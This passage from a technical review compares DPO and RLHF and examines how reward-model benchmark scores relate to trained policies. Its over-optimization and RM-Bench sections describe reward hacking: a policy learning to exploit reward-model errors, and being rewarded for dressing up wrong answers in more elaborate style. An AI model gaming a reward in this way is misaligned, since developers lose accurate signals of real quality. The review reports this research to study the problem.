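Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed the separate reward model mathematically. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect training, and ask whether each model is flexible enough to represent its ideal solution. The answer determines which method can win:

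- **Both models are flexible enough.** The two methods end up equally good.
- **Only the policy is too limited.** RLHF with a separate reward model does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. It learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available.
- **Only the reward model is too limited.** DPO does at least as well, because it never relies on the faulty reward model.
- **Both are too limited.** Either method can win. If the two models can represent exactly the same rewards, the methods tie.

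They argue that DPO has a harder task when data is limited, because a DPO model has to set the probability of every token, while a reward model only has to score finished answers. The right probability for a token depends on how good all the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them, so a simple reward can become a complicated target for the policy.

The proof uses an artificial task with two-token answers. Each token has d features, but only k of them affect the reward for the first token. With n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data for the same error, ignoring constant factors. The faster rate requires limiting the number of features the reward model may use, which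 ordinary training does not do. In small experiments with GPT-2, however, an ordinary reward model also learned preferences better than DPO when data was scarce.

Shi and colleagues cite Ivison and colleagues' results to support the claim that RLHF can beat DPO when the reward model is good. The results fit the theory but do not test it, because PPO also trains on newly generated answers, which could explain the same difference.

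Two experimental studies suggest that fresh answers from the model being trained improve preference tuning. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary DPO and with an online version, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt and an automatic scorer picks a chosen and a rejected one. They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO. Instead of using a value model, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

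On Math500, a set of maths problems, ordinary DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, while online DPO raised it to 58.7% and GRPO to 58.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 judged the answers, ordinary DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. A version of DPO that updated the answer-writing model only once every 100 training steps did as well on maths as the fully online one. DPO's loss therefore works about as well as GRPO's when the answers come from a recent enough version of the model.

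In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion with small Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8k. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of 19 DPO variants was significantly better than the original, while a version of GRPO scored 58.0% to DPO's 49.1%. But the same GRPO method scored slightly below DPO at 0.5 billion parameters, and Li did not run it on the larger models. On a harder maths benchmark, the five methods tested were within about half a point of one another. The rankings also changed with model size. SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, was the worst of these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best of those tested at 7 billion.

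### What open training recipes use

Many developers now use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of a modern training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI had already used this sequence for its OLMo 2 models, following DPO with PPO for the smaller models and with GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter one (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

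The last stage differs from the PPO runs described above because the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore have different effects in these recipes. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO raised its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a programming benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9, but lowered IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval to 89.0. MMLU stayed at about 85 throughout, much like the flat factuality scores in 2024. The developers also found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

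A recipe that works for one model can fail on another. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's preference data on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. DPO at first made the model less accurate, although the same recipe had caused no such problem on a conventional model. DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the model's parts.

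Amazon's recipe leaves out DPO. Chang and colleagues instead finish with GRPO against a learned reward model, so that the language model learns from its own current answers. They put this stage last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit. The stage raised the language model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult user requests from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The official chat model built on the same base still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

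## Whether better reward models produce better language models

RewardBench tests reward models on prepared answers, but developers use them to train a policy or to pick the best of several answers the policy has written (best-of-N). To test whether reward models with higher scores also work better for these uses, Ivison and colleagues built four, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one was trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs, more than four times as many as UltraFeedback. The team then used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B against each reward model on UltraFeedback's prompts.

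| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8k after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | about 51 | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

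Switching the 13B reward model to the mix raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower. Only the 70B UltraFeedback model improved the overall average, also by 0.6 points. About 0.4 of that came from the maths benchmark GSM8k, which rose by five points and makes up a twelfth of the average. Two runs of the same PPO set-up had differed by half a point, so both changes could be noise. But if a 19-point gain on RewardBench helped much in training, the effect should have been visible.

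Part of the reason may be that about 7.5 of the 19 points came from RewardBench's Safety section, where the reward model's score rose from 52.2 to 85.9. The SFT model already scored 91.8 on the team's safety benchmarks, so a reward model that judged refusals better had little room to improve it.

Gains were larger with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generated 16 answers to each question and every reward model chose from the same 16. All four reward models raised scores on the eight benchmarks that call for long answers, by 5.8 to 10.3 points. The two 70B reward models did best, although the 13B mix model had the highest RewardBench score.

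Best-of-16 and PPO differ most on GSM8k. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 67.5% when the 70B mix reward model chose among 16 answers, but only to 51.5% when PPO used it to train a policy. The reward model could evidently pick out correct solutions that the SFT model sometimes wrote, but PPO turned little of that ability into a better policy. Ivison and colleagues conclude that improvements in reward models are hard to pass on to the policy. A drawback of best-of-16 is that the model has to write 16 answers to every question.

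### Over-optimization

Training harder against a reward model does not solve the problem, because past some point the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. Ivison and colleagues looked for it in two ways.

They first lowered β, the weight of the KL penalty. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, whereas with the 70B model it peaked at one of the lower values. A comparison at a single fixed β would not show this practical advantage of large reward models.

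They also trained their best policy for three passes through the prompts instead of one. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout. Its score for instruction following on IFEval peaked after half a pass and its GSM8k score after one, and both then declined. Its MMLU score hardly changed. In some of the team's other experiments, training beyond one pass made the policy collapse entirely.

AlpacaEval 2 was probably the exception because its judge, GPT-4, had also labelled the training data. A developer who tracked only that benchmark would have trained for too long. The decline in maths may mean that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, but preference tuning can also weaken skills that the reward doesn't cover, a loss that earlier researchers called an "alignment tax".

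### People as judges

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people compare language models trained with different reward models. They chose nine popular reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a random place in the ranking. The researchers then used DPO on these pairs to train nine policies that differed only in the reward model used. Chatbot Arena users compared the policies' answers without knowing which policy had written each one, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

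The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the Arena, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. That difference corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked first on RewardBench that October, produced a policy that scored 1173. The result suggests that by late 2024 a model's rank near the top of RewardBench was a poor guide for choosing among the top models. It doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones, because all nine came from the top of the leaderboard.

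Frick and colleagues offer a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts from benchmarks such as MATH, each with 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Of the measures they tried, accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena results best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With nine policies, a correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine policies, so the best one probably looks somewhat more predictive than it is.

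A reward model's scores on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the Arena results better than its average score did. This is probably because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, so one weak area can do damage that strength elsewhere doesn't offset.

A reward model can often disagree with individual votes and still rank chatbots much as voters do. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest figure of any model listed. Yet the ranking of the 20 chatbots based on its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. Errors on single answers average out over thousands of comparisons, but they do so less easily in training, because the policy learns from single answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's own summary, therefore suggests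 using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing chatbots.

### Style and substance

Style can also give away the right answer in parts of RewardBench other than maths, because a strong model often wrote the chosen answer and a weak model the rejected one. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) mostly removed this clue by having GPT-4o write both answers, one with a subtle error. They then made three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists.

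In one example of the problem, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested. It picked the correct answer in 89.0% of pairs when that answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On maths, that last figure was 28.4%. Training a policy with PPO against such a model could reward it for presenting wrong solutions in a more elaborate style.

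To check whether RM-Bench predicts training results, Liu and colleagues used four of the PPO policies from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, each trained with a different preference dataset. RM-Bench scores correlated with the policies' results on maths, code and safety at 0.55 (p = 0.07), and RewardBench scores at 0.21 (p = 0.51). Neither correlation is statistically significant. The p-values imply 12 data points, which would be four policies on three kinds of task, so the points are not independent.

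RM-Bench also compared classifiers and DPO models trained on the same preference data. The DPO model's implicit reward was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the classifier for all four datasets, as long as the reference model was available. Other controlled studies had mostly found classifiers better, so which type does better seems to depend on the test.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to the original benchmark. Five of RewardBench's authors worked on it, but Choi did not. She did co-write the paper on WildChat, which supplied most of the prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

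In five of the six domains, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones:

- **Factuality:** the wrong answers contain errors, often subtle ones.
- **Precise instruction following:** only one answer obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u".
- **Maths:** the questions range from school geometry to college calculus.
- **Safety:** the model should recognize when to refuse a request.
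- **Focus:** the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question.

The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the correct ones, so that training doesn't teach a policy to say "red" every time.

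Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong ones. If a model won 90% of single comparisons and its errors were independent, it would beat all three wrong answers only 73% of the time.

In the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first with 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Precise instructions were the hardest domain, where the top-ranked model scored 66.3%.

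Changing a judge's instructions can change its score by several points. In one popular technique, the judge first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the question. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that this lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 57.0 to 50.6. The model wrote its rubric before seeing the answers, so it often left out the criterion that separated them or required one that didn't matter.

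Their alternative is a reusable guide for each domain that explains how to compare answers and what to prioritize. A program generates several candidate guides, tries them on 100 benchmark cases, and keeps the best. With these guides, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score on the remaining cases rose from 68.3 to 86.8. These averages leave out Ties and cover only part of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the published ranking.

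Some of this gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. The Safety score, for example, rose from 68.0 to 96.4, and the benchmark's makers chose the rules for what counts as a proper refusal. A judge that has learned those rules from 100 examples will score higher, but it may not be better at judging answers for a developer with different rules.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

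Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 answers by Tülu 3 8B SFT, on seven benchmarks covering maths, code, facts and instructions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the resulting performance was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which helps to produce a high correlation, but the relationship is much stronger than any found for training.

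They then trained the same SFT model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on Tülu's preference data scored 60.3. The table shows six of the 17 runs.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
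| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruined the policy, so a very low benchmark score is a warning sign. But nine reward models from the policy's own family, with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 69, all led to PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7, with no upward trend. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. That policy beat the DPO model by 0.4 points, a narrow margin given that the team reported the best checkpoint from several PPO settings.

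Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but it was nearly useless for PPO. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was built on Tülu 3. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so different fine-tuning was enough to cause the mismatch. All three reward models built on Llama Instruct did poorly in PPO, and lowering β did not close the gap. Reward models from the policy's family also did worse when their training data came only from Skywork, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs.

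A developer relying on other benchmarks would have made the same mistake. On the original RewardBench, the Llama-based reward model scored 88.9, and the one in the third row scored 77.0. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Why accuracy can miss what training needs

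Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart, because it raises an answer's probability more the further its reward is above the average. If all the answers the language model tends to write get nearly the same reward, it has almost nothing to learn from.

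The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward, over the answers that the policy writes to a prompt. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and their true quality is low, medium and high. Reward model A scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and reward model B scores them 0.5, 0 and 1. A ranks all three pairs correctly and B gets one wrong, but B's variance is 2,500 times as large (about 0.167 compared with 0.00007).

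Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, this minimum is about 14 times as long for A as for B, other things being equal. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the initial gradient and the higher derivatives are both small, so the gradient stays small for a long time. A small initial gradient would not be enough on its own, because it could grow quickly once training began.

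Multiplying A's scores by 50 would fix this toy case, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model separates other answers well but gives similar scores to the ones this particular policy writes. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. This might explain the family effect in the RewardBench 2 runs, though Malik and colleagues did not report the variance of their reward models.

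Best-of-N avoids this weakness because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model therefore always picks the best answer available, however small the gaps between scores. This fits the RewardBench 2 results, in which accuracy predicted best-of-N performance well but PPO performance poorly.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM in place of true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixes of Pythia's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. Pythia improved much more slowly when trained with this reward model than with the less accurate ones.

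After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on Pythia's own answers and that gain was −0.28, which is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that works poorly for training. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

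During the first two passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell, as in the over-optimization experiments. Variance affects how fast a policy changes, but continued improvement depends on the reward model's accuracy.

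A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. The best reward model varied by language model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance every time. It also produced the largest rise in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.
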